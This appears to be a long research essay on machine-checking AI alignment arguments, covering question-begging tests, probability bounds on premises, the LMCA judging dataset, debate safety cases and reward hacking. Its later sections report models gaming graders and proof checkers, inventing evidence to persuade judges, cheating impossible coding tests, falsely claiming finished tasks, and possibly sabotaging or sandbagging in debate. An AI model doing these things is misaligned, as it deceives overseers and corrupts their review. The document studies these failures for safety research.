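Without comparability, Eder and Ramharter's version does not beg the question under the strict test, because the greatness premise no longer follows from the conclusion. Rushby calls it weak begging when the premise follows only after one adds comparability, or the milder condition that the greatest beings are comparable with all others. A reviewer can always find some addition that makes the premise follow, so the strength of the charge depends on how innocuous the addition is.

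P3, for example, passes the strict test, since a system might stay on merely because nobody tries to switch it off. P3 follows from the broad conclusion if we add that only systems able to resist their operators stay on. But that addition is doubtful, so the charge of weak begging is doubtful too.

Under Rushby's third test, a premise indirectly begs the question if, after some routine steps in the proof, it supplies exactly the statement still missing. The premise that real things are greater than unreal ones does this. When Rushby left it out and let PVS simplify the rest, the statement left to prove was that one being is greater than another, given that the first exists in reality and the second does not. The premise is that same statement generalized to all beings.

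Rushby had used the same premise in 2013. He thought then that it protected his version from the charge of circularity, though he admitted that his premises came close to encoding the conclusion. Every necessary premise fills some gap in a proof, so this test can make good premises look suspect too. In his slides *Mechanically Assisted Examination of Begging the Question in Anselm's Ontological Argument*, Rushby calls indirect begging "not a smoking gun" but says it can "suggest a crime scene".

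### Ordinary reasoning fails the test too

The step from P and "if P then C" to C is called modus ponens, and hardly any reasoning is more common. It fails Rushby's strict test. Once we accept P, "if P then C" is equivalent to C, as Lean confirms:

```lean
theorem begs {P C : Prop} (hP : P) : (P → C) ↔ C :=
  ⟨fun h => h hP, fun c _ => c⟩
```

Rushby accepts this result. He calls a premise "obviously question begging" if it is just the claim that the other premises imply the conclusion, because the argument can then no longer surprise anyone.

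Rushby also holds that arguments by elimination beg the question, though the philosopher John Barker held that they do not. Suppose an engineer reasons that the fault is in the model or the test, that it is not in the test, and that it is therefore in the model. Given the second premise, the first is equivalent to the conclusion. But the engineer may have had good reason to believe the first premise before learning anything about the test. The strict test checks only what follows from what, not where the engineer's evidence came from.

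Oppenheimer and Zalta objected that Rushby's test also flags another harmless argument, in which A is equivalent to B, B is equivalent to C, and so C is equivalent to A. Rushby replied, "I accept the charge," if their complaint was that his definitions do not discriminate well enough. He offers the tests as a way to find suspicious premises and leaves the verdict to human judgment. He adds that begging the question makes an argument less persuasive but not invalid.

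A broader test would be useless. In any valid argument, each premise implies that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion. If that were enough to make a premise question-begging, every premise of every valid argument would be question-begging. Rushby (2022), in *Mechanized Analysis of Anselm's Modal Ontological Argument*, runs into this difficulty with another of Anselm's arguments. The argument assumes that God's existence is possible and that if God exists, he exists necessarily. Logicians treat what is possible as true in some possible world, and what is necessary as true in all of them. If God exists in some possible world, he exists necessarily there, and so exists in every world, including ours. The premise about necessity therefore implies that if God's existence is possible, God exists. Since the other premise says that God's existence is possible, the conclusion follows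 by modus ponens.

Rushby found the same pattern in all five published versions he examined. He concedes that one can derive a statement of this form from any valid argument, but calls these versions trivial because their premises express it so directly.

Authors can pass the strict test by assuming more. Suppose the developers trained S with M. The premise "If the developers trained S with M, then S is honest" then fails the test. "M makes every system honest" passes, because S could be honest even if other systems are not. But the general premise is at least as likely to be false, since a single system that M does not make honest would disprove it. It may have better evidence, such as experiments on many models, but the test does not take evidence into account. A developer who rejected every premise that failed the test would therefore push authors to assume more.

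Rushby suggests asking where a premise came from. The charge of begging the question is fair if the author seems to have worked backward from the conclusion, but not if the author had independent reasons for the premise. Applying this test to an AI-written argument requires judging how the system arrived at the premise, although one attraction of machine checking was that it did not depend on knowing or trusting the author.

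### How doubts about premises add up

Reviewers are rarely certain of every premise, so they need to know how much confidence in the premises carries over to the conclusion. Patrick Suppes and Ernest Adams studied this in the 1960s and 1970s. If premise i has probability pᵢ, the conclusion C of a valid argument satisfies

P(C) ≥ 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ),

where P(C) is the probability of C and Σ means "add up over all the premises". The reason is short. C can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of being false.

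Small doubts add up quickly, as the table shows for premises that each have a probability of 0.95.

| Number of premises | Guaranteed minimum for P(C) | Probability that all are true, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 |

To guarantee 0.95 for the conclusion of an argument with ten equally probable premises, each premise would need a probability of 0.995.

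The right-hand column assumes that the premises are independent. Premises in an alignment argument often rest on the same theory or the same experiments, so they may well be true or false together. If ten premises, each with probability 0.95, are always true or false together, the probability that all are true is 0.95. If no two are ever false at once, that probability falls to 0.50.

Adams and Levine's *On the uncertainties transmitted from premises to conclusions in deductive inferences* (1975) showed that if an argument needs every premise, the doubt about its conclusion can equal the sum of the doubts about its premises, so logic alone cannot improve the bound. If the sum exceeds 1, the conclusion can have probability zero. Deleting unneeded premises does improve the bound. For example, if four of ten premises, each with probability 0.95, are unnecessary, deleting them raises the conclusion's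 guaranteed minimum probability from 0.50 to 0.70.

A low minimum probability is not evidence against the conclusion, which may be true for reasons outside the argument. With twenty premises at 0.95, the guaranteed minimum is zero, but the conclusion could still be certain. Adams and Levine also note that people who reason from only two, three or four premises are unlikely to reach a highly improbable conclusion. Short arguments with well-supported premises can therefore still give strong support to their conclusions.

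The formula also depends on reviewers assigning the right probabilities. P1 is the claim that *every* system with goals prefers to stay on, so a reviewer who believes that 95% of them do should give P1 a probability close to zero, not 0.95. Splitting a premise can also change a reviewer's estimate. Someone who gives P1 a probability of 0.95 as a single statement may give 0.90 to each of P1a and P1b, which guarantees only that both are true with probability at least 0.80.

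### Premises about the world

Rushby compares Anselm's argument with aircraft certification. Before regulators rely on a proof about an aircraft's software, someone has to ask whether the premises are true of the real aircraft and its surroundings, which engineers can check by inspecting and testing the aircraft. Nobody can check Anselm's premises this way, and Rushby describes them as "armchair speculation". Many premises in conceptual alignment research can't be tested yet either, because they concern systems nobody has built.

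Two valid arguments can reach opposite conclusions about a model S. The premises of the first are that training method M makes every model honest and that the developers trained S with M, so S is honest. The second is the same except that "dishonest" replaces "honest". In each argument, the premises are consistent, a model could meet the conditions, every premise is necessary, and no premise fails Rushby's strict test. At most one argument is sound, and finding out which, if either, requires studying what M does to models.

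## Who judges the premises: human experts and AI judges

When no experiment can test a premise, a developer could ask human experts or judge models to weigh the reasons for and against it. Their accuracy is hard to measure because there is no answer key for a claim like P1, that every system with a goal prefers to stay on.

### Rating objections instead of conclusions

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, grade arguments instead of conclusions because there are no agreed answers to check the conclusions against. Philosophers have settled few of their large debates, but opposing sides often agree about which arguments matter. For example, people who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness has little force against someone who defends the theory only for finite cases.

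The dataset, called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), consists of short texts that each take a position, critiques of those texts, and expert ratings of the critiques. The topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. One position looks much like a formalized argument. It claims to derive an "ought" from an "is":

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
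2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and the position being critiqued is that both premises merely describe facts. One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts rated it 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1 overall, since premise 1 only reports what someone believes. A better critique is that the "ought" is in premise 2, which implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. The same experts rated this one between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the first critique 0.9, so it accepted an objection to the wrong premise even though the argument is valid and has only two short premises.

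Experts give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument |
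| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good the critique is, starting from centrality times strength |

Centrality times strength estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. Suppose the position is that X and Y are independent and each 50% likely, so Z, which follows from either, is 75% likely. Refuting X brings Z down to 50%, a loss of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. The chess program from the switch-off argument would score 1 on both centrality and strength against the version that includes P3, since that version needs P3 and the program refutes it. Its centrality would be 0 against the narrowed version.

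Raters give little or no credit to a critique that merely disagrees, cites what most philosophers think, or calls a plausible claim unjustified without saying why. If a position is ambiguous, they mainly judge the critique against the plausible reading on which it does worst, which favors the position's author. A reviewer of a safety argument would want the opposite rule for premises, because an author who can switch to another reading after each objection has not committed to any one claim.

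### How well the experts agree

To measure agreement, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate the same 52 critiques and two more rate some of them. The raters scored the critiques independently, then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. The distance between ratings was a weighted average of the gaps between scores. Individual raters were 0.08 to 0.13 away from the group's final average before the discussion and 0.06 to 0.07 away afterward. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.17 away. The comparison somewhat favors the people because their own final scores went into the average.

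Most large disagreements arose because raters read the text differently or disagreed about how much detail a refutation needs. They resolved nearly all of these through discussion. In one case, raters agreed closely on how strong a critique was even though they held opposite views about its conclusion, which supports the idea that people can judge arguments without first settling the debate.

Three large disagreements remained. One concerned the claim that only interference by other people can make a person unfree. A critique of this claim is that it is odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78 because raters disagreed about how compelling this comparison was. Premises about the goals or honesty of future systems may often rest on similar intuitions.

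### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

By August 2026, LMCA had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 expert ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents an index in which LMCA makes up 60% of a model's score and two other benchmarks, ACCoRD and DTBench, make up 20% each. The project is a collaboration between Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization.

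According to the research organization Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Expert ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge would not match them perfectly. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement among raters that such a judge would score about 85. With perfect scores on the other two benchmarks, its total would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

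As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 (95% confidence interval ± 2.1). Claude Fable 5, which beats Opus 5 on many other benchmarks, scored lower on this one, even with Opus 5 answering any questions Fable 5 refused. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of slowing. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will begin to reach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. Newer models may already score higher than Opus 5.

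ACCoRD tests whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent. For example, if one copy of the model gives a probability for A and a separate copy gives one for "A and B", the second number should not be higher. Models generated nearly 14,000 such constraints, and the index uses 567 that researchers checked by hand.

A checked argument imposes the same kind of constraint. Suppose a judge model gives each of two premises a probability of 0.95 and the conclusion 0.60. If the conclusion follows from the premises, its probability must be at least 0.90, so at least one of the three numbers has to change. A developer could run this test on a judge model for every proof that the kernel accepts. The test would expose incoherent probabilities, but a judge that assigned a probability of 1 to a false premise and to everything that follows from it would pass.

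DTBench covers decision problems in which an agent interacts with copies of itself or with someone who can predict what it will do. Its 407 scored questions have objectively correct answers. Random guessing gets 40% of them right, according to Epoch AI, and Fable 5 got 98%. Another 130 unscored questions ask about matters on which experts disagree, such as what to choose in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a near-perfect predictor. A disputed premise in an alignment argument is more like these 130 questions than the 407 scored ones.

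### Training a judge on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (August 2026) describes an attempt to use LMCA's ratings to build a better judge model. The researchers started from Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model whose internal probabilities they could read. They showed it a position and a critique and asked for a rating from 0 to 9. They then averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, without having it write out its reasoning. This method gives the same rating every time and requires no examples of good written reasoning, which experts would find much harder to supply than ratings.

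They then trained the model to put most of its probability on digits near the expert's rating, with less on digits further away. This penalized a near miss less than a large error. Training on the average alone would have let the model produce a middling rating by putting half its probability on the lowest digit and half on the highest.

The researchers scored the result by comparing critiques of the same position two at a time. If experts rated two critiques 0.9 and 0.2, the error was 0.7 when the model ranked the worse one higher and zero when it ranked them correctly. Before training, Qwen's average error in a small test was 0.108. Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.065 when it answered directly and 0.050 when it reasoned first.

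The researchers repeated the training on five different splits of the data, and Qwen improved on unseen critiques each time. Overall, it closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8. Further training on one of the splits helped more. The error there fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data, and to 0.053 in a run of twelve passes that used only 262 critiques.

Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques. One test set had 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The untrained model rated 29% of them at least 0.9, compared with 10% of 42 equally weak critiques written by people. After training, it rated no critique in either group that high. The untrained model may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for good reasoning. But the dataset includes many model-written critiques selected using judge models, including some that those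 judges overrated, so this set may be harder than a typical sample.

The trained judge kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it had not just memorized phrases. After three passes, it did less well on Mandarin translations and was worse than the untrained model on two of the five divisions. The longer run cut the error on translations from 0.098 to 0.055. The judge could still be relying on features that survive rewording and translation, such as the kind of objection a critique raises. The researchers expect that models trained to score well with such a judge would learn to exploit its weaknesses.

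Some people think it is a mistake to make models better at conceptual reasoning. The blogger williawa (2026) argues in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* that today's somewhat misaligned models don't scheme (pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate) in large part because they reason poorly about concepts. Supporters expect better conceptual reasoning to help safety research more than it helps schemers. A judge that outputs only a digit adds little to this danger on its own, but the danger would grow if developers used its ratings to train more general models.

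### What the scores mean for a list of premises

LMCA was designed to avoid judging conclusions, but anyone judging a premise on its own has to accept or reject it. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that when a position rests on one contentious view and a critique only disputes that view, raters have to take sides. Formal checking makes this more common, because it leaves only the premises, the definitions and the translation to dispute.

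Reviewers can still grade objections to a premise, as LMCA's raters do. A strong objection is a reason to reject the premise, but the absence of one may only mean that nobody has thought of it yet. The trained judge became better at dismissing bad critiques, but when the premise is false, dismissing a good critique is the worse mistake.

LMCA's raters also do little empirical investigation. If a critique makes an empirical claim that is hard to verify, a rater may score the critique on an uninformed guess about whether the claim is true. This is reasonable for a test of reasoning, but a judge with an excellent score may have no special ability to tell whether method M makes models honest.

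A developer also can't treat a judge's ratings as probabilities. Correlation measures whether ratings rise and fall together, so a judge that turned every expert rating r into 0.5 + r/2 would correlate perfectly with the experts while rating almost everything too high. If this judge rated an argument's premises, an average premise would look well supported, and the formula for adding up doubts would set the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability far too high. A developer would need to test separately whether premises rated 0.95 are true about 95% of the time, which requires premises already known to be true or false.

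The scores also reflect the judgment of a small group of researchers working on the same project. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, and about two thirds of the ratings are hers. Other researchers in the group rated some of the same critiques, and their agreement with her shows that the ratings reflect more than her own taste. But Cooper and colleagues note that different raters might have produced different results. If all the raters shared a mistaken assumption about AI, they would give low ratings to a critique that correctly attacked it, and a model that correctly rated that critique highly would lose points.

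Finally, Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could score well by recognizing a critique's style instead of judging its argument. Most model-written critiques in the dataset are weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong. The rewording test is reassuring about whether the trained judge relies on exact wording, but less so about whether it relies on subtler differences.

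### Debate over a single premise

Reviewers have limited time, and a checked argument may have twenty premises. A debate between two models could direct their attention. The author's model defends the argument, another model attacks the premise it rates weakest, and after some exchanges a judge rules on that premise alone. In the switch-off argument, the attacker might choose P1 and describe Conitzer's system, whose main goal is to be turned off. The judge would then decide only whether such a system is possible and whether it counts as having a goal.

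Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debates in which honesty is the best strategy if the rules are right. The debaters repeatedly narrow the dispute to a smaller question, and the judge rules only on the last one. When both debaters are strong, the outcome of one line of argument can be evidence of how all the others would have gone, much as a single game of Go is evidence of which player is better.

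The sketch assumes, among other things, that the debaters try their best. A model might avoid certain good counterarguments during training so that training does not reinforce them, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out robustly. In a debate over premises, the attacker could always pass over the false premise and pick a harmless one.

Debate also assumes that a dishonest debater cannot win with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation. Formal checking helps by ruling out invalid steps in the proof, but the flaw could still be a false premise among many plausible ones. Some arguments also have no single weak point. Small doubts about all the premises add up to a large doubt about the conclusion, but a debater attacking the argument may still lose the debate over any one premise.

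Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Buhl and colleagues have in mind, might handle this better. One model proposes smaller claims in support of an answer, and another assigns a probability to each. For a checked argument, the second model would have to assign a probability to every premise, and a developer could then add up the probabilities that the premises are false. The protocol works only if small changes in the assigned probabilities do not change the final answer. Otherwise it returns no answer, which is safe but not useful.

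The judges also have to be good enough. Random mistakes should cancel out over many training debates, but the models would learn to exploit systematic ones. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. They suggest testing judges on questions with known answers, such as mathematics, but admit that the results may not carry over to questions without known answers. LMCA provides some evidence about conceptual questions, but because it compares judges with experts, it can't reveal where the experts are wrong.

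Even if all of this holds, the sketch allows some errors. It covers settings where a few bad outputs cannot cause a catastrophe and where developers keep training the system while they use it. Accepting an argument that a powerful new model is safe to release may be a single, irreversible decision, so a low average error rate would not be enough. Buhl and colleagues do not think developers could make a strong safety case of this kind with current techniques.

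They also warn that when judges assess claims one at a time, a term may change its meaning between claims. Suppose one judge takes "prefers to stay on" to mean that a system sees some advantage in staying on, and accepts P1. Another takes it to mean that the system wants to stay on more than anything else, and accepts P2, because such a system would surely use its ability to resist. Each ruling is reasonable, but no single meaning makes both premises plausible. The kernel ensures that PrefersOn is the same symbol throughout the proof, but it doesn't check that the judges understand it the same way. Every judge should therefore work from the same written definitions, and at least one should read all the premises together.

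Experiments on debate have given mixed results. Buhl and colleagues, reviewing work up to 2024, report that debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, such as a text that only the debaters could read. They report no such benefit when the debaters had little or no informational advantage. A dispute over a conceptual premise is probably closer to the second situation, because the judge can read everything the debaters can and needs help thinking it through. Much stronger debaters might still help by finding objections that the judge would not have thought of.

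### Prose, premise list or both

How an argument is presented to judges also affects what they can notice. Suppose an author submits the one-sentence switch-off argument, and the translator makes it valid by adding P3, the premise about ability.

| What the judge reads | What is easy to notice | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The English sentence | The stated reason, that a system cannot achieve its goal when off | The unstated assumption about ability |
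| P1, P2 and P3, with definitions | P3, which the chess program refutes | That the translator added P3, and the author's reason for P1 |
| Both | That P3 is missing from the English | Less, but there is more to read |

A judge who reads only the list may reject the argument because of P3, even though the author might have accepted the narrowed conclusion. The list also omits the author's reason for P1, which is the target of Thorstad's objection about systems with several goals. But a bare list gives an author less room to persuade by style, which could matter if judge models overrate fluent writing, as the untrained Qwen model seemed to. Well-chosen predicate names can still make a premise sound better than it is.

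LMCA's raters and models read ordinary text, so its scores apply to the first arrangement. The LMCA experiments compared models with experts and a trained judge with an untrained one, but did not test the same argument in different forms. The Aunt Dahlia case shows that a numbered list does not prevent mistakes, though it is a single example with an older model. Lalwani and colleagues compared GPT-4o's reading of prose with a formal check, and each method did better on one of the two test sets. But they tested whether inferences were valid, not whether premises were true.

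A direct comparison would be fairly cheap. Researchers could take arguments whose premises they know to be true, replace one premise in each with a false one, and randomly assign judges to read the prose, the list or both, with equal time. The researchers would then count how often judges found the false premise and how often they rejected a true one. In some cases, researchers should put the error in the translation instead, which only judges with both texts have a fair chance of finding. Another group could read the list without being told that a proof assistant had accepted the proof, to test whether knowing this makes judges less careful about the premises.

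## What happens when AI systems are trained to pass the check

A developer can use a check to audit finished work, in which case the verdict of the kernel and the reviewers has no effect on the AI system that wrote the argument. A developer can also use the verdict as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more common. If the grader gives a high score whenever the kernel accepts an argument's proof and the reviewers accept its premises, the model learns to write arguments that pass.

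If reviewers only audit an AI system's arguments, the system doesn't change, so reviewers who catch nine in ten false premises this month will probably catch about as many next month. Rewarding the system for passing the check changes what it writes, and the reviewers' past success rate may no longer apply. Even without training, a system is under some of the same pressure if developers send back rejected arguments and it submits forty versions until one passes.

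### How errors move into the premises

Suppose developers reward a system for producing an acceptable version of the switch-off argument. Its first attempt omits the claim about ability, so the kernel rejects the proof and the attempt earns nothing. Its second attempt adds P3, that every system with a goal can stop people from switching it off. A reviewer thinks of the chess program and rejects P3. The third attempt replaces P3 with two premises: every system with a goal has some influence on its surroundings, and every system with such influence can stop people from switching it off. Together these imply P3, so the chess program refutes one of them as well. But a hurried reviewer may grant both, in which case the attempt earns the full reward.

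After many rounds of training, gaps in the reasoning become rare, and so do the false premises that reviewers know how to refute. The false premises that reviewers miss become more common, because they are the only errors that still score well. This can happen without the system intending it, because training reinforces whatever scores well, whether it is an honest mistake or a lie. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without getting better at what the score was supposed to measure.

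Bowkis and colleagues argue that when AI agents doing alignment research are trained on human feedback, the errors that remain are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. They assume throughout that the agents are not scheming. Human researchers also write to win approval, but training on human feedback optimizes for approval more strongly, and further training could make the remaining errors even harder to find. Today's errors are often easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task in 29% of samples.

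They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people don't look for because people wouldn't make them. Their example is an agent that names a test file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. The mistake is trivial to fix once somebody notices it. In a formalized argument, a similar mistake might be using a library term that behaves strangely in one special case, like Mathlib's matrix inverse, which is defined as zero when the matrix has no inverse.

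Solutions for superhuman systems may also rest on arguments that people cannot follow, because they use unfamiliar concepts or rules of thumb that a model has learned from enormous amounts of data. A proof checker can check a proof that no person understands, but it cannot help reviewers judge a premise that relies on a concept none of them has. Reviewers would have to accept or reject such a premise without understanding it, for instance based on how well the author's other premises had held up.

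### A calculation with invented numbers

In this invented example, an AI system writes 1,000 arguments, of which 100 are sound, 400 have a gap in the reasoning and 500 are valid but have a false premise. Reviewers accept 90% of the sound arguments, 40% of those with gaps and 10% of those with false premises. The developers then add a formal check that removes every argument with a gap, and train the system on the combined verdict of the check and the reviewers. After training, all 900 unsound arguments are valid but have false premises, and reviewers now accept 40% of them.

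| Arrangement | Sound, accepted | Gap, accepted | False premise, accepted | All accepted | Share of accepted that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 90 | 160 | 50 | 300 | 30% |
| Reviewers and formal check | 90 | 0 | 50 | 140 | 64% |
| The same, after training | 90 | 0 | 360 | 450 | 20% |

The formal check more than doubles the share of accepted arguments that are sound, but training the system to pass the check then lowers that share below what it was before the check was added. To the developers, this looks like progress, because the share of the system's arguments that are accepted has risen from 14% to 45%, and all the accepted arguments have valid proofs.

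Training has two effects here, and a formula separates them. If a share s of all arguments is sound, and reviewers accept sound arguments at rate a and unsound ones that pass the formal check at rate r, the share of accepted arguments that are sound is

sa / (sa + (1 − s)r),

provided that every unsound argument passes the formal check, as it does after training. With s = 0.1, a = 0.9 and r still at 0.1, the result is 50%. So the share would fall from 64% to 50% even if the new false premises were no more convincing than the old ones, merely because the arguments that used to fail the formal check now pass it. The rest of the fall, from 50% to 20%, comes from the rise in r. To get back to 64%, reviewers would have to accept at most 5.6% of the unsound arguments.

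The example also assumes that training produces no additional sound arguments, which is pessimistic. If r rises to 0.4 but training also raises the number of sound arguments from 100 to about 444, the share stays at 64%. The share therefore depends on whether the system learns to find true premises faster than it learns to find false ones that reviewers accept.

### What human and AI judges learn to accept

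The best-known evidence that training can raise r with human reviewers comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. The reward for story answers came from a second model that predicted human ratings, and the reward for programs came from passing two very simple tests. Forty-five people then judged the results, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

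After the models were trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Evaluators also accepted more wrong answers. The share they accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one experiment with stories, from 47% to 70% in another, and from 30% to 48% for programs. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that still passed the few tests evaluators ran.

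These numbers now look unreliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model supplying the reward never received the story. The model in training received an extract too short to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. In one of the three experiments, Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but withheld the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human study.

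The corrected experiment is encouraging for questions whose answers both author and judge can look up. A reviewer cannot do this for a claim about AI systems that nobody has built. In that respect, the review resembles the original experiment, in which the judge could reward only how an argument sounded.

Later work has found the effect with AI judges and without this flaw. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had small models answer grade-school math problems and judge their own answers without an answer key. Zhou then trained the models toward the answers they had approved, using the key only to measure accuracy. In the main experiment, the judge's approval rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Approval did not inflate when Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the key, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdict.

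Accuracy was that low because Zhou kept the model from reasoning before it answered. With reasoning, the model was right 84% of the time before training, and approval exceeded accuracy by only about 9 percentage points after training. A system that is usually right makes few errors that could be convincing. Nobody knows how often current systems are right about the premises of alignment arguments.

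Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* what can happen when a model is rewarded only for persuasion. They built a game from records of criminal trials in London between 1674 and 1913. A small model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played a juror and stated how likely it was to convict, and the prosecutor's reward was the rise in that number. Against a juror who began doubtful, the prosecutor invented about one piece of evidence per game before training and more than six after 100 training steps. Sound logical appeals were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from invented evidence.

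Wei and colleagues then asked the prosecutor models whether the invented claims were true. The models often said yes, and later versions were worse than earlier ones at recognizing the same inventions, so part of the increase in invented claims was error rather than deceit. However, inventions from later in training were easier to recognize, contrary to Bowkis and colleagues' expectation that mistakes would become ever subtler. This was presumably because this juror did not punish crude inventions.

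*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that the factors that made chatbots more persuasive to people on political issues also tended to make them less accurate, although 81% of their claims were accurate overall. The number of checkable facts in a conversation was the best predictor of persuasion. Readers may similarly trust a long list of specific, factual-sounding premises more than they should.

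Training against a judge can also work. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a small model that was trained to write mathematical proofs, with rewards from a judge model that had a grading guide. Its scores rose on two separate proof benchmarks as well as in training. A good judge has a chance of catching the errors in a mathematical proof because they can be found in the proof itself. But a false premise about what training method M does to models may look the same on the page as a true one.

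### Rewards from a checker that covers only part of the task

The kernel checks only whether the premises are enough to prove the conclusion. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model on a reward with a similar limitation. To explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, the model had to name the features of the request that decided the outcome. Because the rules were a short program, the researchers could compute exactly which features mattered and give every explanation a true score.

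One of the flawed graders checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, and ignored whether each one was relevant. The model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. Late in training, one explanation named eight features when three were enough. The flawed grader's average score reached 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training the same model on the true score instead raised that score to 0.87.

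A proof checker used as the only grader would have the same weakness. Adding a premise to a valid argument never makes it invalid, so a system trained to pass the checker can always add more. Lists of axioms and tests for unneeded premises would catch padding, but not a false premise that the proof uses.

Some grader flaws did no harm. When Arunkumar and colleagues had a language model identify the features an explanation named, then scored the explanation with the exact rule, the trained model did about as well as one trained on the true score. Random grading errors weakened the training but did not lead to padding. Harms like padding came from graders that overrated some behavior the model could easily learn. In repeat runs with other models and settings, the grader that checked only sufficiency always lowered the trained model's true score, but by widely varying amounts.

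Models have also reportedly exploited proof checkers themselves. According to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), Ren and colleagues found in 2025 that the prover model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had exploited a flaw in Lean 4.9.0. Developers can fix such flaws, as Lean's developers did repeatedly in 2026, but weak theorem statements are harder to rule out. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a paper on proving programs correct, warns that models can satisfy a verifier by writing specifications so weak or empty that almost any program meets them. The equivalent in an alignment argument would be a definition of "honest" that any model satisfies.

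Kim and colleagues found little gaming when models wrote the formal text and the proof in one pass, but they tested models as released. Their result does not show what the same models would do after thousands of rounds of training that rewarded proofs that compile.

### Training the judge along with the author

If a fixed judge becomes less reliable as a model is trained against it, developers can keep retraining the judge on the errors it misses. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, rated. The prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly when it played a "helpful" role, and for incorrect ones that the verifier rated highly when it played a "sneaky" role. After each round,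 the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds and repeated the process.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The errors that the verifier still missed became fewer and subtler. In one late example, the flaw is a wrong translation of the problem's words into equations. A proof checker would miss this kind of error because the algebra that follows can be valid.

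As training went on, human contractors working under time limits judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately, although Kirchner and colleagues describe the sneaky-prover part as a possibly flawed pilot study. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, a difference they call the legibility tax. But the correctness-only model's solutions eventually became largely unintelligible.

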